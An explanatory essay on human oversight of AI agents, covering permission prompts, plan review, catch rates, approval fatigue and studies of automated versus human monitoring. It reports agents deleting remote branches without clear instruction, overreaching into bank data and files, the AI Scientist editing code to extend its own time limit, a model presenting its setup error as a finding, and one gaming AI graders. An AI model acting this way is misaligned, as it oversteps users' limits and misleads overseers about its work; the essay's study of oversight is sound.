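# Human-in-the-loop oversight of AI agents: safeguard or illusion of control?

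## What does keeping a human in the loop of an AI agent mean?

A human in the loop is a person who must approve, correct or accept what an automated system does before it takes effect. Engineers and armed forces used the phrase long before today's AI. It is now the standard assurance about AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks by taking many actions on their own. When OpenAI added an agent mode to ChatGPT in 2025, it promised users "you're always in control" because the software would request permission before consequential actions and users could interrupt it at any time. Passi and Singh (2026) quote that promise in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study for the research institute Data & Society. They doubt it, pointing out that a pause button helps only users who can tell what the agent has done and when to press it.

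### How an agent carries out a task

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a file system or a command line. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text for a person to act on, an agent takes actions itself. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code, describes a cycle in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes or needs human input. Four components shape the agent's behaviour: the model, the instructions and limits it runs under (the "harness"), the tools it can use, and the environment, meaning the files and systems it can reach. For example, a model without access to the expense system can read a hotel receipt but cannot file the claim.

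A routine programming task illustrates the cycle. Software teams keep their code in a repository, which records every change. Programmers work on branches, parallel versions of the code where they can try something without disturbing the main one. Local branches are stored on one programmer's computer, while remote branches are stored on a server that the whole team shares. Old branches accumulate over time. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case adapted from the company's internal incident log, in which a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the remote branches, built a text pattern to select some of them, and ran a command to delete the matches. The user may have meant only the local branches, and Anthropic classes the deletion as destructive and irreversible.

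The goal here was four words long, so the agent's plan had to include decisions about what counted as old, which copies to touch and whether to ask first. Of the actions that followed, listing the branches was harmless, but deleting them could have resulted in both a tidy list and the loss of colleagues' work. The run also leaves a trace, a record of the agent's steps, tool calls and stated reasons, which someone could later use to work out what happened. Passi and Singh call the difference between what a user asks for and what the agent does the "goal-plan-execution gap". It arises because the user has delegated discretion along with the labour, and the agent may misread the goal or carry out a sound plan badly.

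### Where a person can step in

A person can act on this process before the agent starts, while it runs, or after it finishes. Passi and Singh call these practices steering, real-time monitoring and post-hoc auditing.

Before the run, the user can set limits. In Anthropic's Claude apps, a user can mark an action as always allowed, needing approval, or blocked, so that the agent may read a calendar freely but must ask before it sends an invitation. A rule against deleting anything on the shared server would have covered the branch case. The user can also ask for a plan. In Claude Code's Plan Mode, the agent lists its intended steps, and the user edits or approves the whole plan before the agent carries it out. A line reading "delete remote branches older than six months" would have exposed the misunderstanding. Users do seem to engage with plans. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now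 the default in Claude Code* (2026), they reject 39% of plans, against 3% of requests to approve a single action. The two figures are not directly comparable, since a user may reject a plan over taste, while most single commands are routine. Steering an agent can also be laborious. Passi and Singh found that sparse instructions leave the agent to guess, while exhaustive ones take so much effort that they defeat the purpose of delegating.

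During the run, the main form of oversight is the permission prompt, which asks the user to approve or refuse an action before the agent takes it. Claude Code long showed one by default before it ran a command or modified a file. In August 2026 Anthropic began replacing that default with an automated check on several of its plans, although according to its documentation a user's own "deny" and "ask" rules still apply first. In the case of the branches, the prompt would have shown the delete command. To refuse it for the right reason, the user would have needed to read the pattern, work out which branches it matched, and notice that the command targeted the server. A person who has already approved dozens of harmless prompts may not look that closely. The alternative is to let the agent run, watch its progress and interrupt when something looks wrong.

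After the run, the person reviews the output, the trace or both. In software, this usually means reviewing a pull request, which is a proposed change to a code base. Nuro, a company that runs Claude Code agents overnight, has them return finished pull requests for its engineers to review by morning. A bad pull request does no harm to the main code until somebody merges it, so the engineers can still reject it. If an agent deletes a branch, however, the harm is done before anyone reviews it, and a user who reads the trace the next morning can only find out what was lost. Anthropic's automated check allows edits to files inside a project without examining them, because people can review them later in the project's version history, but it examines shell commands and other actions with wider effects.

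Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, make a related distinction between control and oversight. They use "control" for measures that operate before or during a system's work and aim to prevent failure. Oversight is part of management and governance or happens afterwards, and often serves to detect failures, repair them or discourage future ones. They add that oversight can prevent harm only if it is connected to some form of control. A user who spots the wrong pattern in the trace but cannot stop the command has detected the error without preventing any harm.

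### In the loop and on the loop

A human on the loop watches the agent act by itself and may intervene. The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" were already used for weapons when Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) defined an in-the-loop weapon as one that can select targets and deliver force only with a human command, and an on-the-loop weapon as one that can do so under an operator who can override it. The practical difference is that if the human does nothing, an action waits under in-the-loop control but goes ahead under on-the-loop control.

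The same machine can run with a person in the loop or on the loop. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius drone, which its maker, Anduril, has marketed as having an operator "on the loop". In a 2023 interview, however, the company's chief executive said that an operator must still make the final call to strike, which puts that person in the loop. With a coding agent, the choice is a setting that people change as they gain experience. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, a security newsletter's account of a usage study by Anthropic, reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and that by 750 sessions the share had passed 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in roughly 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers.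 The newsletter interprets this as users deliberately switching from approving each step to stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but an interruption rate does not show whether people stopped the right actions or stopped them soon enough.

Calling a system "human in the loop" or "human on the loop" does not guarantee meaningful oversight. Human Rights Watch (2013) counted some weapons with a human technically on the loop as fully autonomous, because the supervision was too limited to make a difference. Many agent deployments also involve a person in some actions but not others. If an agent works while an engineer sleeps, and the engineer reviews its pull request in the morning, the engineer is in the loop for the merge but out of the loop for every command the agent ran. A description of an agent as having a human in the loop is therefore incomplete without specifying which actions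 wait for that person.

### Two jobs for one person

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the idea of a human in the loop to three fields. In aviation, the human is an operator who prevents harm when automation goes wrong. In weapons policy, the human authorises a consequential act. In machine learning, the human provides labels and corrections that help to train the model. An agent's user can fill all three roles with one click, which stops a command or permits it on the user's authority, and may later serve as training data.

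Two of the roles matter most for safety, catching errors and authorising actions, and they are easy to confuse. A human factors standard from the US Federal Aviation Administration forbids automation that removes the user from command, because the user is ultimately responsible for the task and because automation can fail. The possibility of failure calls for someone who catches errors, while responsibility calls for someone who authorises the action and answers for it. A manager may have the authority to approve a deletion but be unable to read the command, while a junior programmer may see the mistake but lack the authority to stop it.

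US weapons policy leans towards authorisation. The Department of Defense requires that its systems allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and that the people who authorise or operate them act with care and within the law of war. It does not require a human in the loop, although Horowitz (2025) observes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that officials often cite such a rule. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described industrial plant operators whose remaining work was to monitor the automatic system and, if it failed, to call a more experienced colleague or take over. She also remarked that people stay in such systems partly because the public will not accept high-risk ones with no human component, a reason that applies even if the operator never catches a fault.

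Manheim and Homewood distinguish legal accountability from meaningful oversight. They write that legal accountability may require a human, but that meeting the conditions for meaningful oversight does not assure it. They also warn that a person assigned to approve a predetermined decision can provide only a "veneer of human oversight". With agents, the person who approves the actions or checks the output is often the same person who set the task and wants it finished. That person may take the blame for an error they had little chance of seeing.

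### What makes a reviewer a safeguard

Passi and Singh name four conditions for effective oversight: the reviewer needs adequate knowledge of what the system can and cannot do, sufficient observation of its actions, meaningful control over its behaviour, and the ability to intervene in time. In the branch case, the reviewer would need to know that the agent can reach the shared server and may fill gaps in a vague request without asking. They would also need to see which branches are about to be deleted, which a scrolling log of commands may not make plain, and be able to withhold the agent's permission to delete. Intervention means refusing before the command runs, and it depends on the other three conditions. In the agent systems they observed, builders emphasised intervention and neglected knowledge and observation, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account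 of what an agent has done. Where those conditions are missing, Passi and Singh call the oversight "nominal". Much of their evidence comes from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, so it is better evidence of how oversight fails than of how often it fails.

One famous success of human oversight fits the four conditions well. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, an officer in the Soviet air defence forces, received computer warnings of an imminent nuclear attack and judged them to be a malfunction. Kobi Leins and Anja Kaspersen, in the Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* (2021), stress that Petrov understood the limits of the machine's analysis, had the power to override it and had 30 minutes to decide. They note that many automated systems act in milliseconds. A permission prompt does wait for an answer, so the user of an agent may have time to decide,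 as Petrov did, but lack his understanding of the system's limits.

The conditions describe what a reviewer needs, but the reviewer is a safeguard only if the review stops errors that would otherwise pass, does so in time, and isn't too burdensome.

The basic measure of a check is its catch rate, the share of wrong or dangerous items it stops. This differs from the share of decisions that are right. If two of an agent's 200 permission prompts are dangerous, a user who approves all of them is right 99% of the time but has a catch rate of zero. In an experiment that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their prompts, and 143 refused it, a catch rate of 13.6%.

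The rest of the test is meant to avoid giving the reviewer too much credit. If the shared server already rejects the deletion of protected branches, a reviewer who also refuses it adds nothing. A refusal that comes after an irreversible deletion is useless, though the same delay would do no harm to an unmerged pull request. The test also has to count how much review reduces the agent's usefulness, because a reviewer who refused every action would have a perfect catch rate and an agent that did no work. Passi and Singh make the milder point that agents lose much of their practical value if users must review everything.

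Writers disagree about how well human review works, and some hold more than one of the main views. Passi and Singh consider human oversight indispensable because better agents will fail less often but will still fail. Leins and Kaspersen of the Carnegie Council think much of it is oversight in name only, because no single person can understand and oversee every part of a complex system. Anthropic sells the automated alternative, which it reports blocked 89% of the commands in the same experiment. It would let software handle routine approvals but still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Mitchell and colleagues believe human review can be repaired through deliberate friction, fewer and better-chosen decisions, and training that keeps reviewers' own skills in use.

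## Why would an agent's work need human review at all?

People give two main reasons for reviewing an agent's work. The technical reason is that agents make mistakes and somebody has to catch them. The moral reason is that some decisions ought to have a person who makes them and answers for them. Both can lead to the same approval button, so the difference is easy to miss. It matters because agents are improving quickly, which weakens only the technical reason.

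### The technical argument

Agents can make mistakes that are hard or impossible to reverse. They may delete files without telling the user, send money that nobody authorised, or publish private data. Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers cannot remove these risks by testing before release. Agents handle tasks without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list every sequence of actions they might take or every way they might fail. Testing long sequences also costs far more than testing single answers, and most organisations that use agents could not afford to do it thoroughly. Checking the finished output also misses many errors, so Mitchell and colleagues conclude that somebody has to judge the agent's actions while it works.

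Some people in business trace the need for checks to the technology, not to ethics. George C. Lee, co-head of the Goldman Sachs Global Institute, says in Axios' *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* that the bank uses human "checkers", especially in sensitive workflows, because of "the probabilistic nature of the technology". Jason Bloomberg, an industry analyst, writes in SiliconANGLE's *Why 'human in the loop' falls short* (2026) that agents tend to go wrong because language models are nondeterministic, so companies need some way to govern them. Bloomberg also wants humans to keep making business decisions, but he considers a human in the loop a poor way to ensure that.

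"Nondeterministic" means that the same instruction can produce different results, because a language model usually picks its words by chance from a range of likely ones. An agent that passed a test may therefore behave differently the next time. Randomness is different from unreliability, since an agent might word a correct email in a hundred different ways and a faulty calculator can give the same wrong answer every time. An agent's work needs review because some results will be bad and nobody can predict which.

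The technical argument does not fully justify human review. It shows that something should check an agent's actions before they do lasting damage, but other software could do the checking. Engineers can also make the damage easier to undo. If a team's server kept deleted branches for 30 days, the team would have that long to restore any that an agent deleted by mistake.

### How small errors add up

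Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right 99% of the time, and the task takes 100 steps. If every step has to go right and each is independent of the others, the agent would complete the task only about 37% of the time (0.99^100). To complete it 99% of the time, the agent could get only about one step in 10,000 wrong.

The calculation is useful as a warning, but it predicts poorly because neither assumption holds well for agents. An agent sees the results of its actions and can fix many of its mistakes. When a program it has written crashes, for example, it can read the error message and try again. If it repaired nine mistakes in ten, only one step in 1,000 would leave a lasting error, and the chance of finishing without one would rise from 37% to about 90%.

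Many errors can also share one cause, such as a misread goal, so they are not independent. In an extreme case, an agent gets every step right in 99 tasks out of 100, but misunderstands the other task and gets every step of it wrong. It still averages 99% per step, but it completes 99% of its tasks instead of the 37% expected if errors were independent. Clustering makes failed runs rarer than the simple calculation suggests, but also worse. Mitchell and colleagues describe how an agent may misreport what a tool returned, or call a real tool with the wrong settings, and then carry the mistake through the rest of its plan.

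The way an agent gets around an obstacle can itself be a failure. Passi and Singh give the example of the AI Scientist, a system that the company Sakana AI introduced in 2024 to automate research. Its developers had limited how long each experiment could run. When experiments exceeded the limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend it, when it should have made the experiments faster. In a tally of completed runs, that might count as a recovery, although it defeated the purpose of the limit.

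### How reliable agents are in late 2026

The better evidence on how often agents fail comes from giving them whole jobs. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, tested six models on tasks that its own staff do. They included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models at the top of its index of general capability. None met the standard that Epoch sets for employees, reports Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

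In an earlier round of the same exercise, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements Epoch would apply to an employee's work, and that Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do. Someone who read only the write-up could have believed that finding without knowing about the set-up mistake.

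The models may have met the easier requirements and missed the hard ones, so the 65% average is not a success rate. It also excludes a basic chart-making task, which Hong and colleagues dropped because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

Results on other tests vary widely with the difficulty of the work and the definition of success. The Remote Labor Index gives agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and counts a project as automated only if human judges find the result at least as good as a paid professional's. The best agent automated 2.5% of projects when the index first appeared, and Claude Fable 5 has since reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026)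 reports a best score of 12% on a benchmark built from demanding fields such as chip design and quantitative trading. Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of simulated nine-hour office workdays, while 13 of the 18 models tested stayed below 20% (EconoTimes, *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays*, 2026).

A model can also score well on average while fully completing few of its tasks. The company Rox tested 49 models on 36 sales tasks. Most of the leading models averaged between 85% and 91% but fully completed only about 30% of the tasks, according to EconoTimes' *Rox's Revenue Bench Finds Leading AI Models Fully Complete Only About 30%* (2026). The full-completion rate matters more to a reviewer, because somebody still has to find the one wrong price in an otherwise sound sales proposal.

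These figures count work that fell short of a standard, which does not mean it caused harm. Fable 5.1 designed a cluttered graphic for Epoch, for example, that endangered nobody. The figures are good evidence that people should check what agents deliver. The case for having people approve an agent's actions in advance depends more on how severe rare failures can be, which these tests do not measure.

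### When the goal is the problem

Better models would lower these failure rates, but Passi and Singh do not expect them to close the goal-plan-execution gap between a user's request and the agent's actions. Execution mistakes, such as misusing a tool, should become rarer, but mistakes about the goal are harder to eliminate because users often don't fully specify what they want. If a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches" without having decided which ones to delete, even a more intelligent agent cannot infer that decision from the instruction.

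Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship who writes about AI, asked the agent Fable 5.2 to recreate a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, and to make it fun. The first version was an accurate but joyless fifteen-week course website with tests. The second was a children's game that involved ringing bells. The agent made each correction within minutes, but only after Mollick pointed out the problem. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) reported no major factual errors, and he could not always tell whether the trouble was a difference in taste, a weakness in the model or his failure to say what he wanted.

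An agent that can solve hard problems may still misread what its user wants. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra will solve extremely hard problems yet struggle to work out the user's intent. He had thought that AI had moved past this weakness, which suggests that some models have it more than others.

Some failures that seem to come from vague instructions are failures of competence. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of agents on tax work, includes a client who asks whether to sell her former home in October 2026 or January 2027. The agent correctly answered that either date would satisfy the residence requirement for a large tax break. It did not add that she would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027, which would matter a lot if the sale fell through or was delayed. A good accountant would have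 mentioned the deadline without being asked, so a better model presumably could too. Mollick's case is different, because nobody could have known which version of the course he would enjoy until he had seen one. As models improve, more of the remaining disagreements should be like Mollick's.

Human assistants also receive vague instructions, and their managers cope by answering questions and looking at drafts, not by approving every keystroke. Vague instructions are therefore a good reason for a person to check an agent's plan and result, but a weak reason for that person to approve every command. The case for checking the plan and result is stronger because people's standards can shift once they see the work.

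In some fields, the method matters even when the result is right. Scientists trust a finding partly because others can reproduce and dispute the method behind it. An agent improvises, and its final output may not show its assumptions and shortcuts. Passi and Singh therefore hold that scientists must examine the steps an agent took before treating its results as valid. A researcher must be able to defend those steps to properly defend the finding, even if it is true.

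### The moral argument

Queen's University's *Human-in-the-Loop Is Not a Technical Detail. It's an Ethical Position* argues that keeping a person involved is a moral decision, because efficiency cannot replace accountability and nobody can fully automate judgement. The essay, based on conversations with two researchers at the Canadian university, rejects the view, often held by engineers, that the human in the loop is a feature to add early and remove once systems become trustworthy.

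One of the two, the neuroradiologist Benjamin Kwan, studies language models in medical education, where committees use them to summarise evaluations of trainee doctors. If a committee holds a trainee back because of a member's judgement, the trainee can ask for the reasons and challenge them. When the judgement comes from a software summary, it can look as though the system simply followed the rules, and it is harder to say who should answer for the decision. Kwan does not think software should ever replace the human in these decisions, and he wants what he calls a "professor-in-the-loop".

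The other researcher, the computer engineer Ali Etemad, has found that the choice of training algorithm can affect bias even when the data and model stay the same. Fairness can also conflict with performance. One way to treat two groups equally is to make the system worse for the group it serves better, which most people don't want. Somebody has to decide how much performance to give up for fairness. That decision depends on values, so a more accurate model would not remove the need for it.

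Parts of the essay are about reliability. For example, Etemad worries about invented references that sound authoritative, but a model that stopped inventing them would remove that worry. Etemad also argues that people subject to a serious decision deserve a person who can give reasons, reconsider and take responsibility. This argument holds whatever the error rate, but it doesn't cover everything an agent does. It applies to a serious decision about a trainee doctor, but not to one that only concerns an old software branch.

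Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, drew a similar line in a discussion of military AI that Axios quotes. He said he had never heard anyone argue that AI should decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, or that it should not intercept incoming missiles when there is very little time to act. He saw a large grey area between those cases. Most people would probably still object to an automated nuclear launch even if the software were proven to make fewer mistakes than a president.

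### When the agent is better than its reviewer

The two arguments lead to different conclusions when the agent makes fewer mistakes than the person who checks it. As Axios points out, human-in-the-loop oversight is based on the assumption that people make better decisions than AI, which is not always true.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions and gets 10 of them wrong. Its reviewer catches half of the errors, which saves five decisions, but also overrules 3% of the 990 correct ones, which spoils about 30. Review has turned 10 errors into 35. In general, review reduces the number of errors only if

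*c* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*)

where *e* is the agent's error rate, *c* is the reviewer's catch rate and *f* is the share of correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly overturns. With an error rate of 1% and a catch rate of 50%, the reviewer must overturn fewer than about one correct decision in 200. The better the agent becomes, the harder that is. If all errors cost the same, the technical argument for this reviewer has lapsed.

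Some errors are more harmful than others, though. Refusing a harmless command may waste a minute, while approving a destructive one may lose a database. In this example, review would still be worthwhile if a missed error did more than about six times as much damage as a wrong refusal. The technical argument for review can therefore still hold after the agent becomes the better judge, but only where its errors are severe. For routine work that people can easily redo, the argument stops applying early, as has begun to happen with Epoch's charts.

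The moral argument still applies, however rarely the agent is wrong. If the 1,000 decisions were about which trainees should pass, those the agent failed would deserve a person who could explain the decision and reconsider it. But requiring a human ruling in every case would now mean about 25 more wrong decisions. One alternative would be to let the agent's decisions stand by default and make a named person responsible for the policy, the explanations and the appeals. Kwan would probably object, since he wants AI to be only "another voice at the table". Still, the moral argument supports making someone accountable for the decisions more strongly than it supports having someone review each one.

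### Would better alignment make review obsolete?

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that better alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, will gradually remove the need for vigilant oversight. On this view, the long-term solution is preference-based training, in which people rate a model's outputs and developers train it to produce more of what they rated highly. Agents are becoming more capable, and the best score on the Remote Labor Index has risen about sixfold. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model scores 72.6%, against 65.7% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, in roughly half the time per task. These gains in capability do not necessarily make agents aligned.

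Mitchell and colleagues reply that the objection relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated. They also doubt that a perfect agent is possible, because a system flexible enough to serve many users will face conflicting needs. They argue more specifically that people tend to prefer fluent, agreeable and confident outputs, even when those outputs make them less sceptical. Training on ratings from tired or over-trusting users will therefore reward whatever wins approval, including summaries that discourage a closer look. They would accept preference-based training as one part of oversight, but only if developers check users' approvals against an independent measure of how well those users review.

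Mowshowitz describes a related problem in GPT-6.2 Astra. He finds it very good at producing output that an AI grader will rate highly, whether or not that output matches the user's intent. This is one commentator's judgement of one model, but the model is among the most capable available, so greater capability has not solved the problem.

Mitchell and colleagues also point out that safety frameworks and regulations still require oversight. That is a reason to provide it, but it doesn't show that oversight works, and a rule can stay in force after the reason for it is gone.

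Their reply works better against the idea of a perfect agent than against a more modest objection. Even while agents remain imperfect, review can become obsolete one task at a time, as soon as the harm it prevents on a task no longer justifies the labour and delay. Where errors are still severe enough to justify a reviewer, Passi and Singh argue that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because its users become complacent and its failures are harder to notice.

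## Do people stop dangerous actions when asked to approve each one?

People mostly approve dangerous actions when asked, according to the most direct evidence. In an experiment published by Anthropic in August 2026, about six in seven people approved a clearly dangerous command shown in a permission prompt. People did better in an independent test with plainer questions. However, many users of coding agents have stopped answering such prompts.

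### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in an environment built for the purpose. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so an approval never ran anything harmful. Anthropic also put the same commands through its auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions.

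The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, while auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. Testers caught about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's catch rate stayed flat.

The decline fits approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes with approving many similar requests. But fatigue can explain only a small part of the failure, because even testers who had seen few prompts missed about five in six dangerous commands. Each tester also saw just one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people and can't show whether any one person became less attentive. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start.

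Because each person was observed only once, the average also doesn't show how much individuals differed. Perhaps one tester in seven was reliably vigilant, or perhaps every tester would notice about one dangerous command in seven. An employer could get good review by choosing reviewers carefully only in the first case.

### What a person adds to the software

Anthropic reported that auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved and allowed 6 that they refused. The other numbers follow by subtraction.

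| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

On these figures, a person reviewing every command that auto mode allowed would have caught 6 of the 116 dangerous ones, about 5%, raising the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. Adding auto mode to a human reviewer makes far more difference, since auto mode blocked 800 of the 910 dangerous commands that the testers approved.

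If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the software's, they would have caught about 16 (13.6%) of the 116 commands the software missed. They caught 6, with a 95% confidence interval for their catch rate of roughly 2% to 11%. The commands the software missed therefore seem to have been harder than average for people too. This weakens the case for a person as a backstop, which depends on people noticing what software misses.

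Those six catches would also take a lot of effort, because somebody would have to keep reading every command the software allows, which in ordinary work is nearly all of them. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* now lists auto mode as the starting mode for interactive terminal sessions, and in that mode those commands run without a prompt. The software goes back to asking the user for approval if it blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, so the user's attention goes to actions the software has stopped, and the user would not see the 116.

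### How far the result can be trusted

Anthropic published the experiment to justify making auto mode the default, and it sells the product that performed better. Its announcement did not report how many harmless commands the testers or the software refused, so readers cannot weigh the two catch rates against false alarms. The 89% catch rate also depends on which commands were chosen. In March 2026, for example, Anthropic reported that auto mode missed 17% of a small set of real cases in which an agent had overstepped.

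The testers were not working on their own projects, had nothing they valued at risk, and may have mainly wanted to finish the session. A developer might react differently to a command aimed at her own database. But people who know they are being evaluated have a reason to be more careful than usual, and Anthropic describes the commands as clearly dangerous. It is hard to say which of these effects was larger.

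Anthropic itself accepts that people can do better than the average tester. In the March post, it wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. The experiment shows how rare such care was among the testers, but it doesn't show how well a careful person would do.

### An independent test with a better result

The closest thing to a replication, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), found people much more willing to refuse. The study recruited 113 US residents who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as handling email and booking an airport ride. Eleven actions were necessary for the participant's assigned tasks. The other seven went beyond them, such as reading recent bank transactions to help with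 a trip budget or publicly announcing that the user was travelling.

One group of 34 people had to approve or deny all 18 actions. They blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and approved 94% of the necessary ones. The overreaching action they missed most often was a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 approved, presumably because it seemed helpful. Excluding that call, they blocked 68% of the overreaching actions.

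Several differences could explain why these people did so much better than Anthropic's testers. The prompts described each action in plain words, including the amount of money, the recipient or the data involved, so nobody had to interpret a shell command. Overreach was also common, at seven in 18 actions, and the session ended before anyone could answer 50 prompts. A catch rate of 13.6% is therefore not a fixed limit on human attention. Yet even in these favourable conditions, two in five overreaching actions got through. About a third of the group let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet that nobody had asked it to touch.

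Yan's experiment also tested whether people read prompts more carefully when software filters them first. In a second group, of 44 people, a model let eight harmless actions run and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven that overreached. Seeing fewer prompts did not make these participants more discerning; they approved 46% of the overreaching actions, compared with 40% in the group that saw every prompt.

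Some of those approvals were legitimate, since a user is entitled to accept $12 travel insurance that she did not request. A third group wrote general rules in advance, mostly choosing to have the assistant ask each time. In 56 cases, the assistant then asked to take an overreaching action that the participant had said before the session it should never take. Participants still approved 24 of these actions. All three groups reported a strong sense of control, including the third, which blocked the least.

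### What approval rates can show

Outside experiments, the most quoted figure is the share of prompts that users approve, which Anthropic put at 93% for Claude Code in March 2026 and 97% in August. Anthropic takes the higher figure as a sign that many users approve prompts reflexively, but acknowledges that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands.

An approval rate alone doesn't measure how often people stop dangerous actions. Suppose five of every 1,000 prompts request dangerous actions. One user refuses those five and another 25 that are harmless but unwanted. A second user refuses 30 that are harmless but unwanted and approves all five dangerous ones. Both approve 97% of prompts, but the first user stops every dangerous action and the second stops none.

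The figure would be more informative if dangerous prompts were common. If 100 of the 1,000 prompts were dangerous, a user who refused only 30 could have caught at most 30% of the dangerous ones. But nobody has shown that dangerous prompts are nearly that common. Users do reject 39% of plans, which makes it hard to believe that they accept whatever appears on the screen.

The prompts that users have turned off are better evidence of weak oversight. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any use of a general programming tool such as Python. The second permission is nearly as broad as the first, because a Python program can delete files as easily as a shell command can. A quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts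 off. Users have nothing to refuse in those sessions, which do not count towards the 97%.

Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Still, the results give no evidence that manual approval protected people better than auto mode in practice.

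### What developers say they do

Two independent surveys suggest that people vary in how carefully they read prompts. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. In the survey, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and a fifth said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee called the careful approach "exhausting", and another said that having to click every ten seconds defeated the point of working faster.

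Skimming can be a sensible way to use limited attention. In the same survey, 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. Someone who quickly approved harmless requests and checked these carefully would approve most requests and still catch most of the dangerous ones. But this works only if dangerous requests stand out at a glance, and Anthropic's testers mostly approved commands that were meant to be obviously dangerous.

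Developers who review code carefully don't seem to review agents' actions more closely than other developers do. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review, and 64% often did so for at least one type. The figure was 61% among developers who said they carefully review most or all of the code that agents write and 67% among the rest, which is not a reliable difference. Reviewing the code afterwards is a poor substitute for reviewing each action, because a command that reads a password file or deletes data may leave no mark on the code.

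Developers who knew about the risks were not more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more carelessly.

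Their results also address the objection that Anthropic's testers had nothing at stake. For six of the seven types of action, developers working on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving without close review more often than other developers did. But developers who inspect diffs, the line-by-line record of what changed in a file, were less likely to approve several risky kinds of action without close review, including destructive commands. These results are self-reported by volunteers, and people probably overstate their own care.

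### When the prompt hides the danger

Even a careful reader can approve a harmful command if the prompt doesn't show what it will do. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains to run. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) gives the example of "make clean && make", a standard command for deleting old build files and recompiling a program. Its effect depends on instructions stored in the project, so it can be harmless in one project and destructive in another, and a reviewer who sees only the command can't tell which.

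Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, looked for such failures in 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. "YOLO mode" is a nickname for letting an agent run without approval prompts. The reports covered 13 agent programs, and most were bug reports on GitHub. Of the 290, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate a way to attack an agent, and 83 describe a weakness not shown to have hurt anyone.

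Failures of user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent's actions through automatically, and in 31 the approval prompt gave too little information for a sound decision. Six reports involved both problems.

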